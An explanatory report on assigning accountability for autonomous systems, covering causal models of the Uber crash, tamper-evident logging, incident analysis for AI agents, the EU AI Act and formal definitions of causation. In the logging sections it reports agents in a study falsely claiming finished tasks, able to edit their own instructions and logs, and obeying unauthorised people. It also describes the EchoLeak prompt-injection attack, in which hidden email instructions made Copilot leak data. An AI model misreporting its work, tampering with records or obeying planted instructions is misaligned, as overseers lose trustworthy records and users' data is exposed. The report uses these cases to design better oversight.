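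In the first design, a chain runs from the driver through the car's path to the collision, which matches the pattern. Similar chains run from Uber and Volvo, with the software or the emergency brake as an extra link. Both Uber and the driver can change the outcome, so it is unclear which of them is accountable. The second design has the same problem until someone decides whose command prevails. In the third, the driver is no longer a candidate, and if Uber has disabled Volvo's brake, Uber is the only one left.

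The third design therefore suits anyone who wants a clear answer about who is accountable. Kacianka notes that companies may prefer the other two, because keeping a human in the loop lets the system make mistakes without making the manufacturer clearly accountable.

However, the design with the clearest accountability may not be the safest. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react to Herzberg and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. A design that ignores the driver's input would remove that chance. A developer could instead let the driver intervene and record who did what, which makes the log more important.

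None of the three models includes a principal. Kacianka expects the authorities to fill this role and says the designers must make sure the authorities get the evidence. In Tempe, Uber gave the NTSB comprehensive data from the trip.

### Testing the equations

To analyse the crash itself, Kacianka gives each variable one of two values, true or false:

- U is true if Uber influences the software or the brake.
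- V is true if Volvo's emergency brake is enabled.
- D, S and E are true if the driver, Uber's software or the emergency brake, respectively, tries to change the car's path.
- T is true if the path changes, and the car hits the pedestrian if T is false.

In the first design, the equations are S = U, E = V if U is false (otherwise E is false), and T = S or E or D. In the second, the driver acts through the software, so S = U or D, and T = S or E. In the third, S = U and T = S or E, so D has no effect.

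Kacianka represents the crash by setting U, V and D to false, so nothing changes the car's path and it hits Herzberg. If U were true, the software would act and the car would miss her, so Uber is a cause.

Under the same test, Volvo counts as a cause in all three designs, because if V is true while U and D stay false, the emergency brake works and the car misses her. This result is odd, since Volvo had fitted a working brake, which Uber's system switched off.

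The error arises because U represents both what Uber's software does and whether Uber has disabled Volvo's brake. When U is true, the software avoids the pedestrian and Uber has disabled the brake. When U is false, the software does nothing and Uber leaves the brake on. In Tempe, the software did nothing and the brake was off, a combination that neither value of U can represent. Kacianka had ruled out Volvo because Uber would always disable Volvo's brake, but in the model Uber disables it only when U is true, and the crash calculation sets U to false.

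Splitting U into two variables solves the problem. Let U1 mean that Uber's software acts and U2 that Uber disables the brake. Then S = U1 in the first and third designs, S = U1 or D in the second, and E = V and not U2 in all three. In the crash, V and U2 are true, and U1 and D are false. The table shows the result of changing one variable while leaving the others as they were.

| Equations | Change | Driver can take over | Machine mediates | Driver has no influence |
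|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Uber acts (U becomes true) | No crash | No crash | No crash |
| Published | Volvo enables the brake (V becomes true) | No crash | No crash | No crash |
| Published | Driver acts (D becomes true) | No crash | No crash | Crash |
| Repaired | Uber's software acts (U1 becomes true) | No crash | No crash | No crash |
| Repaired | Uber leaves the brake on (U2 becomes false) | No crash | No crash | No crash |
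| Repaired | Volvo does not enable the brake (V becomes false) | Crash | Crash | Crash |
| Repaired | Driver acts (D becomes true) | No crash | No crash | Crash |

With the repaired equations, Volvo's decision to enable the brake makes no difference and Uber's decision to disable it does. The driver still counts as a cause in the first two designs.

There is evidence for each change that would have averted the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with the car's emergency braking system on. The car missed her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research in the UK also tested the same model with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

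Uber would have had to do some engineering before it could leave Volvo's emergency braking on. After the crash, it moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system should take priority, and the two systems then ran together. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told the NTSB its revised software would have started braking for Herzberg more than four seconds before the impact.

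The model's variables can only be true or false, which is crude for a car crash. The driver steered 0.02 seconds before impact, so D can be false only if "false" means that she failed to act in time. A collision at under 10 mph counts the same as one at 39 mph, although Herzberg would have had a far better chance of surviving the slower one. Kacianka acknowledges that the model is highly simplified and that most real models would need more than two values.

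### A verdict depends on who drew the model

Further changes to the model can make Volvo a cause again. According to the NTSB, Volvo enabled Uber to design the test car so that the emergency brake would switch off. We can add a variable W for Volvo allowing this, and let E = V and not (U2 and W). If W becomes false, the brake stays on and the car misses Herzberg, so Volvo is a cause, this time because of something it did. Whether it should have refused is a separate question about its duties.

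A small change to an equation can have the opposite effect. Poechhacker and Kacianka (2021), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Context*, show how to model a car that brakes (T) only if the emergency brake (E) and the software (S) agree, unless the driver (D) intervenes, written as T = (E and S) or D. With the repaired values for the crash, the brake is off and the software does nothing, so leaving the brake on is no longer enough by itself, and neither is having the software act. The driver becomes the only cause under the but-for test, although more elaborate definitions of causation can also count the two failures together.

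Kacianka's group has modelled the crash in more than one way. In *Expressing Accountability Patterns using Structural Causal Models*, Kacianka, Ibrahim and Pretschner (2020) included in their model Uber's hiring and training of the driver and its developers' decision to disable the brake. Because everything else in this model traces back to Uber, they concluded that Uber was unambiguously accountable. They found that the RACI pattern fitted this model very well, whereas the model in *Designing Accountable Systems* could not satisfy it.

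Poechhacker and Kacianka argue that choosing a model is therefore partly a social decision. They suggest that many people think of an autonomous car as acting on its own and would choose the third model, which puts the company at fault. Insurers and manufacturers would probably prefer a model in which the driver has some influence. They also cite the philosopher John Dewey, who held that any statement that one event caused another simplifies a more complex situation. An account of the crash could begin with the driver looking away, with her starting the car, or with engineers assembling it. In Poechhacker and Kacianka's view, a model can support accountability only if the people affected can understand and accept it.

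This is a serious objection to treating a model's output as a neutral finding, but it doesn't make all models equally good. The third model is wrong for the Tempe car, whatever people associate with the word "autonomous", because the driver could take over. Engineers can also test whether the emergency brake works independently of the software, as Volvo's system did when a person was driving.

Testing cannot show which variables belong in the model. The NTSB's findings include Uber's supervision of its drivers, Arizona's oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross, but Kacianka's three models include none of them. If a model has no variable for someone's actions, it cannot show that they were a cause. A developer that draws its own model has an incentive to include the driver and leave out the managers who decided that one driver was enough, so an outsider should check which actors are missing.

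A written model allows an outsider to do this check. Poechhacker and Kacianka cite Judea Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's view that once two people agree on their assumptions, causal inference gives them an objective way to interpret new evidence. A manufacturer and a regulator could agree on the model's causal arrows before release, when neither knows whom those arrows will later implicate.

Producing an accurate model in the first place is harder. Kacianka's check assumes that the developer already has one, and Kacianka acknowledges that building one for a system of people and machines is still a hard problem. In *Accountable Software Systems*, Könighofer, Kroll and colleagues report that the computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers at a 2023 seminar agreed that accountability mechanisms urgently need further research.

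### What the log can leave out

A causal model also helps developers decide what to record. To reconstruct a particular crash, investigators need the values they cannot calculate from the model's equations. In the repaired model, these are whether the software acted, whether Uber disabled the brake, whether Volvo had enabled it and whether the driver acted. Investigators can then work out what the emergency brake did. But if the brake was broken, its equation would give the wrong answer, and only a record from the brake itself would reveal this.

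Other questions concern many trips, such as how much Uber's software usually affects the car's course. In Kacianka's third design, Uber influences both the software and the emergency brake, and both affect the course. An engineer who only compares trips might attribute some of the brake's effect to the software. Statisticians call this indirect connection between the software and the course a back-door path. To correct for it, the engineer needs to record either Uber's setting or the state of the brake, but not both.

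Some back-door paths need no correction. Kacianka and colleagues describe a drone that crashes in bad weather after its pilot took off without the required permission. In their model, the weather influences the pilot's decision, the permission influences the take-off, and both the weather and the permission affect the legal visibility limit. One back-door path therefore runs from the pilot's decision through the weather, the visibility limit and the permission to the crash. This path is already blocked because two arrows meet at the visibility limit, and it stays blocked as long as nobody selects or groups the flights by that limit. Kacianka and colleagues conclude that the log only needs to record the pilot's decision, the take-off, the flight and the crash.

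This conclusion holds only if the model has no arrow from the weather to the crash. If a strong gust can bring down a drone whatever its pilot does, the weather affects both the pilot's decision and the outcome, so the log has to include it. Kacianka and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not allow for crashes from other causes, such as engine failure, and would need an extension to include them.

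Leaving out data can also protect privacy. Poechhacker and Kacianka give the example of gender, which a system need not record if the causal model shows no effect of gender on the outcome in question. But the absence of an effect is only an assumption, and a company that has never recorded gender cannot use its own data to check it. It would be safer to record volunteers' gender during testing and leave it out of the released product's log only if it makes no difference.

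## What developers and deployers must assign and record in advance

A causal model can show which facts a log should contain, but usually nobody reads the log until something has gone wrong. By then, the company that kept it may be under suspicion, the entries may be gone, or the missing facts may be with a supplier the investigator doesn't know about. Developers and deployers therefore have to decide in advance what they will record, who will keep it and why others should trust it.

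### Four demands on a log

Kacianka and colleagues want a log to be sound, complete, tamper-proof and efficient. In a sound log, every recorded event really happened. A complete log contains every event it was supposed to record. A tamper-proof log survives fire, water and attempts to change it. Efficient logging doesn't get in the way of using the system.

A cleaning robot with a loose bumper switch has an unsound log because it records bumps in the middle of an empty floor. An investigator who trusts the timing of those bumps will conclude that the robot hit the vase, even if it didn't. Reports written by AI agents, software that chooses and carries out the steps of a task itself, can also be unsound. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty researchers tried to make agents with email accounts, storage and command-line access misbehave.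 Several times, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it hadn't. A log should therefore record what the tools and the operating system did, and not rely on the agent's summary.

A log is complete if it records everything on a list that someone drew up beforehand, so a complete log can still lack the fact that matters. The robot's log was complete if the manufacturer only wanted it to record bumps. Kacianka and colleagues accept that nobody can list every relevant event during design. They suggest log formats that developers can extend after release, combined with an outside observer such as a camera, which may capture events nobody expected. They also want standard date formats and event names so that investigators can compare logs from different systems. Such comparisons hardly matter for one robot, but when several companies' software handles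 the same task, a clock that is a minute fast can make a payment's approval appear to come after the payment went out.

Efficiency limits all of this. An owner who finds that logging drains the robot's battery may simply turn it off.

### Showing that nobody changed the log

If the manufacturer keeps the vase log, it could avoid paying for the vase by changing the time of the last bump from 90 seconds to 105, when the robot should have reached the next wall. Hash chains, digital signatures and append-only storage make such an edit harder to hide.

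A hash function turns any text into a short string of characters, which works like a fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and with a good hash function nobody can feasibly find two texts that share one. A hash chain uses these fingerprints to link the entries:

1. The robot computes the fingerprint of the first entry.
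2. It adds that fingerprint to the second entry and computes the fingerprint of the two together.
3. It continues in this way, so each fingerprint depends on all the entries before it.
4. It sends the latest fingerprint to someone outside the company, such as the owner's insurer.

An investigator can later recompute the chain from the log and compare the result with the insurer's copy. If the manufacturer has changed 90 to 105, the two won't match. The fourth step is essential because a manufacturer that held the only copy could edit the entry and recompute the whole chain. If the robot contacts the insurer once a day, the manufacturer has up to a day to rewrite new entries undetected.

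A digital signature shows where an entry came from. The robot has a secret private key and a public key that anyone may have. It signs each entry with the private key, and anyone can use the public key to check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Signatures alone do not reveal a deleted entry, since the remaining ones still pass the check, but a hash chain does, because the next fingerprint no longer fits. If the manufacturer has a copy of the robot's private key, however, it can sign false entries that pass the signature check.

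Append-only storage lets users add entries but not change or delete them. How well it protects a log depends on who controls the storage. The agents that Shapira and colleagues tested could edit every file in their workspace, including their own operating instructions, and some had administrator rights. Such an agent could also have edited a log on the same machine. Keeping the log on a separate machine, where the agent can only add entries, would be safer.

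These techniques reveal tampering, but Kacianka and colleagues ask for more than that. If a fire destroys the log, the insurer's fingerprint can't restore it, so someone needs to keep a second copy. The techniques also don't ensure that entries are accurate, so a false bump from a loose switch goes into the chain like any other entry.

### What to keep about an AI agent

The vase log has only a few entries. An agent may read dozens of documents and use several companies' tools to complete a single task. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, work out which records would explain a failure. They borrow from accident investigation in fields such as aviation, which traces an accident through a chain of causes from an organisation's practices to an individual's mistake. They sort the causes into three groups:

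- **System factors** are development choices that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, the learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with too many permissions or a web page with false information.
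- **Cognitive errors** are visible failures in the agent's behaviour. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad course of action or carry out a good one badly. Ezell and colleagues use the term to sort failures and do not assume that software thinks as people do.

In May 2025, a change to the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok led it to bring up an alleged white genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations. An investigator who had only the users' questions could not have found that cause.

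One incident can involve all three groups. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, even if the user did nothing. The email was a contextual factor, and the scaffolding's failure to filter out the instructions or stop the data from leaving was a system factor. Copilot's cognitive error may have been failing to distinguish the hidden instructions from a real request, or identifying them as malicious and complying anyway. Ezell and colleagues could not tell which, because the public advisories left out the necessary details. Microsoft has fixed the vulnerability, but outsiders would need those details to judge whether the fix is adequate.

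The framework calls for three kinds of information. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding. They include the model's reasoning trace, the text it writes while working out what to do, although this text does not always reflect how the model reached its output. System documentation covers the model version, its settings, how the developer trained it and what changed in each update. After a serious incident, investigators may also need access to the system to rerun the events. Tool information covers what each tool allowed the agent to do, what the agent did with it, what the tool returned and any errors.

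Much of this is sensitive, so Ezell and colleagues separate what companies should include in every incident report from what they should keep in case an investigator asks. A report would contain the exact model version, a description of the tools and a redacted log, while the company would keep the full log. *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (Williams, Cloete and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar distinction between information that operators provide unprompted and information that others have to request, which is useful only if it still exists when they request it.

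Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping full logs for a default period, and for longer if an investigation requires it or if an agent does riskier work, such as helping with financial decisions or making purchases from a user's account. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept its customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered some customers agreements under which the companies stored nothing unless the law required it.

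The framework is still a proposal. EchoLeak is its only full case study, and Ezell and colleagues had to rely on public information for it, so nobody yet knows how often complete records would be enough to identify the cause.

### A payment to the wrong account

A hypothetical furniture workshop uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. A software company built the agent on a language model that it rents from a model company, and the workshop's bank carries out the payments. A timber merchant emails an invoice for €4,800. The agent prepares the payment, the bookkeeper approves it and the money goes to a stranger. The workshop finds out six weeks later, when the merchant sends a reminder.

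| Entry the investigator needs | Who holds it | What it can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The email and invoice as they arrived, including any hidden text | The workshop or its email provider | Whether someone planted a false account number |
| The agent's task, permissions and spending limit | The workshop and the software company | Whether the agent was allowed to prepare this payment |
| The text that the scaffolding passed to the model | The software company | Whether the scaffolding garbled the number or let hidden instructions through |
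| The system prompt and the log of recent updates | The software company | Whether an update introduced the fault |
| The exact model version and its settings | The model company | Whether the error happens again in a rerun |
| The model's reasoning trace and output | The model company, and the software company if it saves them | Whether the model introduced the wrong number |
| The payment command and the bank's reply | The software company and the bank | Whether the number changed on the way |
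| What the approval screen showed, who approved the payment and when | The software company | Whether the bookkeeper could have noticed |
| The account that received the money | The bank | Where the money went |

The investigator can follow the account number through these entries to find the first one where it is wrong. If the invoice already contains the stranger's number, someone deceived the workshop, and the next question is whether the software company's filters should have caught it. If the number is right in the text that reached the model but wrong in the model's output, the model made the error. If the command is right but the bank's record is wrong, the bank is at fault.

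The approval needs to be recorded with the same care, including what the screen showed. If it showed only the merchant's name and the amount, the bookkeeper never saw the account number, and the click on "approve" is very weak evidence that they agreed to pay that account.

No single company holds all of these entries. If the model company deletes its records after 30 days, its part of the evidence will have been gone for almost two weeks when the reminder arrives. The software company could keep its own copy of everything it sends to the model and gets back, but it might not unless the contract requires it. Before buying the agent, the workshop should therefore ask who will keep each entry, for how long, and whether they will hand it over after a loss.

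The workshop must also decide who sets the spending limit, who checks any change to a supplier's bank details, and who has the authority to stop the agent. If it doesn't, even a perfect log may show how the money left but not who should have prevented it.

### Whose agent was it?

If the agent logs in to the bank with the bookkeeper's password, the bank will record the payment as the bookkeeper's. The agent therefore needs its own credentials, which the workshop can limit and revoke. The workshop must also record who authorised the agent, because the credentials identify only the software.

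The agents in the study by Shapira and colleagues were vulnerable to people who impersonated their owners, and some followed instructions from people who had no authority over them. Shapira and colleagues warn that a displayed identity is not verified authority, and they consider accountability for the resulting harms unresolved. If nobody has verified who gave an order, it may be unclear who is responsible even when the log contains the order's exact words.

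*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from the US standards agency NIST, outlines a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. NIST asked for comments by 2 April 2026 on how to identify agents, authorise them and audit what they do. It also asked about non-repudiation, which means having evidence strong enough that nobody can credibly deny an action later. Digital signatures are a common way to provide such evidence.

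*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a session description from the digital identity conference Identiverse, reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses and that the demonstration project is still planned. The final product will be a practice guide with example implementations, according to Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* (2026). A guide could help the workshop's software company but would not oblige it to do anything.

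Singapore has also chosen guidance over binding rules. In January 2026, its Infocomm Media Development Authority published the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which asks organisations to limit an agent's powers before deploying it and to make specific people accountable for what it does.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act imposes binding duties. Its rules on event logs, technical documentation and human oversight of AI systems cover only those it classifies as high-risk, though some of its other duties apply more widely. High-risk systems include safety components of certain products, and systems for listed purposes such as selecting job candidates. The software that the personnel officer used to rank candidates would normally be high-risk, but an agent that only pays invoices probably would not be.

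The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, as the law firm White & Case explains in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The table summarises the amended rules, which the law firm Osborne Clarke set out in *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

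| Subject | Provider (developer) | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Event logs | Builds in automatic recording (Article 12) and keeps the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 19) | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months (Article 26) |
| Technical documentation | Writes it before release, keeps it up to date (Article 11) and holds it for ten years after release (Article 18) | No matching duty, but must use the system according to the provider's instructions (Article 26) |
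| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can understand, override and stop it (Article 14) | Assigns people with the competence, training, authority and support to oversee it (Article 26) |

These rules would have helped the personnel officer. Her managers never trained her to recognise the cases the software did not suit, and Article 26 would require them to give oversight to someone with that training. Article 14 would require the software company to enable overseers to interpret the results correctly and remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output.

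The logging rules are weaker. Article 12 requires logs to record events relevant to spotting risks, detecting substantial modifications and monitoring the system in use. It lists specific entries only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database they searched, the input that produced a match and who verified the result. Providers of other systems decide for themselves which events are relevant. Article 12 does not mention hash chains or any other protection against tampering. Article 15 requires systems to resist unauthorised outsiders, but the provider may have the strongest motive to edit the log.

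Six months is also short compared with the ten years for documentation. A candidate who learns after seven months that the software may have misjudged her could find that the record of her case is gone, although the manual still exists. Data protection law may shorten the six-month period, and other laws may lengthen it. Article 21 lets authorities, but not the candidate, access the provider's logs on request.

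Providers and deployers must keep only the logs under their control. This duty will fall mostly on the vendor if the rating software runs on the vendor's servers, and on the agency if it runs on the agency's own computers. A company that only supplies the underlying model may be neither the provider nor the deployer of the rating system, so neither's duty covers its logs. Article 25 requires the provider and such a supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The Omnibus made breaches of this duty subject to fines. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

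Article 25 also treats a deployer as a provider if the deployer puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If the agency sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank candidates, it takes on the provider's duties, including technical documentation for software it did not build. The original provider normally has to supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. But if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one, it has none of these duties, and the agency would have to document the system without help from the people who know how it works.

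Providers also get relief for older systems. A provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the rules start to apply can keep selling that system without meeting them until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The personnel officer's agency might therefore wait until then, while a private employer could use the same software indefinitely.

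### What records cost

An agent that can read the workshop's email will log customers' addresses, an employee's sick note and whatever else arrives. Keeping these logs for an investigation that may never happen puts those people's privacy at risk. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacted reports and limited retention periods, but redaction can remove the detail that explains the failure.

Append-only storage can conflict with data protection law, which may require a company to delete personal data. One solution is to keep the email in ordinary storage and put only its fingerprint in the chain, computed with a random number so that nobody can guess the email's contents from the fingerprint. The company can then delete the email and the random number without breaking the chain, but doing so also destroys the evidence.

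Logs grow even when an agent does nothing. By default, the agents in *Agents of Chaos* checked for work every 30 minutes, and each check put their instruction files into the model's input. A full log would contain 48 copies of the same files each day. Developers can save space by storing each version of a file once and logging only its hash after that.

Legal risk is the hardest drawback of keeping records to reduce. If an engineer at the software company had written in the change log that the approval screen should show the account number, and nobody had acted on it, a court might later order the company to disclose that note. Ezell and colleagues observe that uncertainty about liability can discourage organisations from documenting and sharing incidents, and that developers have little incentive to share some of their findings.

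Keeping no records is risky too. If the stranger's account number was already in the invoice, the software company's log is its best evidence that its agent did not invent the number. But a company has to decide what to keep before it knows whether the records will clear it, and one that expects to usually be at fault has reason to keep very little. A legal minimum limits that choice. The AI Act's minimum probably does not cover the workshop's agent, so the workshop would have to get one written into its contract.

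## Finding what caused the outcome

Even with complete records, an investigator has to work out which recorded events caused the harm. The but-for test is often enough. If the furniture workshop's invoice contained the stranger's account number, and the agent would have paid the timber merchant had the number been right, the false number caused the loss. But the test gives wrong or useless answers in some accidents with several candidate causes, and failures in teams of AI agents usually have several.

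### Where the but-for test fails

If the cat and the cleaning robot strike the vase at the same instant, each hard enough to break it, neither counts as a cause under the but-for test, because the other would have broken it anyway. The test also fails if the robot strikes first and the cat lands on the pieces a moment later. The robot clearly broke the vase, but the cat would have broken it if the robot hadn't. Philosophers call this second case pre-emption. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses their usual example, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim and Suzy's rock arrives first.

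Omissions raise a different problem. Suppose the robot is in its cupboard, and the cat comes in through a window that nobody shut and breaks the vase. The vase would be intact if the owner had shut the window, so the owner's failure to shut it counts as a cause. The same is true of the flatmate and of a plumber who was in the flat that morning, and the test gives no reason to single out any of them. An investigator who applies the test by deleting log entries one at a time would instead find none of these causes, because an omission leaves no entry to delete.

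### The law's NESS test

In the 1980s, the tort scholar Richard Wright developed an alternative called the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". Under this test, a condition was a cause if it belonged to a set of conditions that all actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, but would not have been sufficient without that condition. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) calls the test perhaps the closest legal counterpart to the definition that Halpern and Pearl developed in computer science.

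When the cat and the robot hit the vase at the same time, the robot's blow is a sufficient set by itself. Without the blow, that set would no longer be sufficient to break the vase, so the robot was a cause. The cat was a cause for the same reason. Neither blow is necessary in a larger set that contains both, but a blow only has to be necessary in one sufficient set to count as a cause.

The cat that arrives late fails the test because its leap can break the vase only if the vase is still standing. By then the vase was no longer standing, so no set of conditions that actually held contains everything the cat needed to break it.

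The test depends on what "sufficient" means. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020) defines the word using the equations of a structural causal model. If R means that the robot strikes, C that the cat strikes and B that the vase breaks, the equation B = R or C combines the causal laws "if R, then B" and "if C, then B". A set of conditions is sufficient if it fulfils one of these laws.

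### The modified Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl published their definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005, and Halpern simplified it in 2015. It keeps the but-for test but lets the investigator hold some facts fixed while applying it. Take a model M, with outside conditions u. The fact that X has the value x is an actual cause of an outcome φ if it meets three conditions:

1. X = x and φ both really happened: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and φ.
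2. There are other variables W, with actual values w, and a different value x′ for X, such that changing X to x′ while holding W at w prevents the outcome: (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] not φ.
3. X contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it meets conditions 1 and 2.

The symbol ⊨ means that the statement after it is true in the model, and the square brackets contain the changes the investigator makes. X can be one variable or several. If W is empty and X is a single variable, condition 2 is the ordinary but-for test.

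When the cat and the robot strike together, R, C and B all equal 1. Changing R to 0 does not save the vase, whether or not the investigator holds C at 1, so the robot's blow alone is not a cause. Changing both R and C to 0 does save it, so the two blows together are the cause and each is part of it. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. If a heavier vase breaks only when both strike, each blow is a separate cause. NESS counts each blow as a cause for both vases.

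When the cat arrives late, the model needs two more variables. Let RH mean that the robot hits the vase, and CH that the cat hits it while it is still standing. Then RH = R, CH = C and not RH, and B = RH or CH. In the accident, CH was 0. If the investigator holds CH at 0 and removes the robot, the vase survives, so the robot is a cause. Removing the cat changes nothing, whatever the investigator holds fixed. Without a record of who hit the vase, the investigator doesn't know what value to give CH, which is a reason to log effects as well as commands.

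The 2001 and 2005 versions also let investigators give other variables values they never had. Halpern describes a case in which A loads B's gun, B does not fire, and C shoots and kills a prisoner. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause, because an investigator may imagine that B fired and C did not. The 2015 version avoids this by requiring the variables in W to keep their actual values.

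The definition still has problems. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin adds poison only because the antidote is there, to make the bodyguard look good. The definition makes the antidote a cause of the victim's survival, although it only counteracted poison that would not otherwise have been added. Halpern deals with such cases by also considering which alternatives are normal, and concedes that he knows of no convincing argument that any definition is the right one.

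The legal and computer science tests of causation agree more often than their wording suggests. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of the legal NESS test is equivalent to the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time. Every example that Halpern and Pearl had considered met these conditions.

### How close a factor came to being decisive

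So far, something either is a cause or isn't. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, added a degree of responsibility, which is 1/(k+1) for a cause and 0 for anything else, where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before changing the cause would change the outcome.

In an 11–0 vote, five others must switch sides (k = 5) before one voter's choice decides the election, so each voter's degree of responsibility for the victory is 1/6. In a 6–5 vote, every member of the majority is already decisive (k = 0) and has a degree of 1. A voter who backed the loser always has a degree of 0.

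These degrees can add up to more than 1, so they are not shares. They total 6 for the six winners in the 6–5 vote and 11/6 for the eleven voters in the unanimous vote. They also don't measure fault. If five robots hit the vase at once, each hard enough to break it, each robot's degree is only 1/5, but every owner may have been just as careless as the owner of a robot that broke it alone. Still, *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016) reports that the measure broadly matches how people allocate responsibility.

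| Accident | But-for causes | NESS causes | Modified Halpern-Pearl causes | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot and cat strike together, either is enough | Neither | Both | The two together | 1/2 each |
| Robot and cat strike together, both are needed | Both | Both | Each | 1 each |
| Robot strikes first, cat arrives late | Neither | Robot | Robot | Robot 1, cat 0 |
| Cat enters through a window nobody shut | The cat and everyone who could have shut it | The same | The same, if the model includes them | 1 each |

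The robot's figure in the third row is disputable because it assumes that an investigator may imagine the cat leaping at a standing vase and missing. If that is too far-fetched, the investigator has to remove the cat first, which counts as one change, so the robot's degree falls to 1/2. Chockler and Halpern reach both answers for Suzy's rock.

The measure also helps with the variant of the Uber crash model in which the car brakes only if the software and the emergency brake both act, or if the driver acts. The driver's inaction has a degree of 1. The idle software and the disabled brake, which do not count as causes under the but-for test, each have a degree of 1/2.

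### What someone could have expected

Degrees of responsibility depend on what happened, including facts nobody knew at the time. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame. It is the average degree of responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was.

Their example is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen, only one of whom has a live bullet. None of them knows who has it. All ten fire and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the other nine have 0. But if each thought it equally likely that any of them had the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

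The degree of blame depends on whether it is based on what a person believed or what they should have known. Suppose a doctor gives a patient a drug without knowing that it kills people with high blood pressure. The degree of blame is 0 given what the doctor believed. But a lawyer could argue that the side effect is well documented and that the doctor should have checked the patient's blood pressure, and the degree is high if it is based on what the doctor should have known. The same applies to the owner of the cleaning robot, who didn't read the manual.

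Both numbers leave out a person's intentions and available alternatives, so Chockler and Halpern do not offer either as a measure of moral responsibility.

### Asking a language model which agent failed

AI agents that work as a team can exchange dozens of messages before they fail. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) tested whether language models could find the mistake that caused the failure. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, human experts named the agent and step where the decisive error occurred. They used a but-for test, counting a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned failure into success. If several mistakes qualified, they chose the earliest.

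Zhang and colleagues had language models read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time, or repeatedly choose the half they thought contained the error until one step remained. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step. The task was also hard for the three experts, who spent about 84 hours on it in total and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels. They discussed their disagreements until they agreed on one answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) instead treats such disagreement as evidence that a failure can have more than one reasonable diagnosis.

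Some of the difficulty came from the logs, which recorded what each agent wrote but not what it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that the missing inputs made at least 21% of the Who&When cases impossible to diagnose reliably. Its benchmark, TraceElephant, has 220 failures with full inputs, descriptions of the systems, and software for rerunning them. The models in the TraceElephant results below also received the correct answer to the task.

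| Test | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| TraceElephant, outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| TraceElephant, full records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full records and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| DCFA on Who&When, automatically generated systems | Not reported | 44.79% |
| DCFA on Who&When, hand-built systems | Not reported | 20.69% |

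Fuller records helped much more than reruns did. This supports keeping an agent's inputs as well as its outputs, although the gap may also mean that the models could not yet choose useful reruns.

The two benchmarks can attribute the same failure to different agents. Suppose one agent invents a fact and another, whose job is to check facts, misses it. If correcting the invention would have saved the task, Who&When treats it as the decisive error because it came first. TraceElephant attributes the failure to the checker, because the system could still have recovered until the check failed. The attributions differ because the benchmarks use different assumptions about what each agent was supposed to do, not because the causal facts differ.

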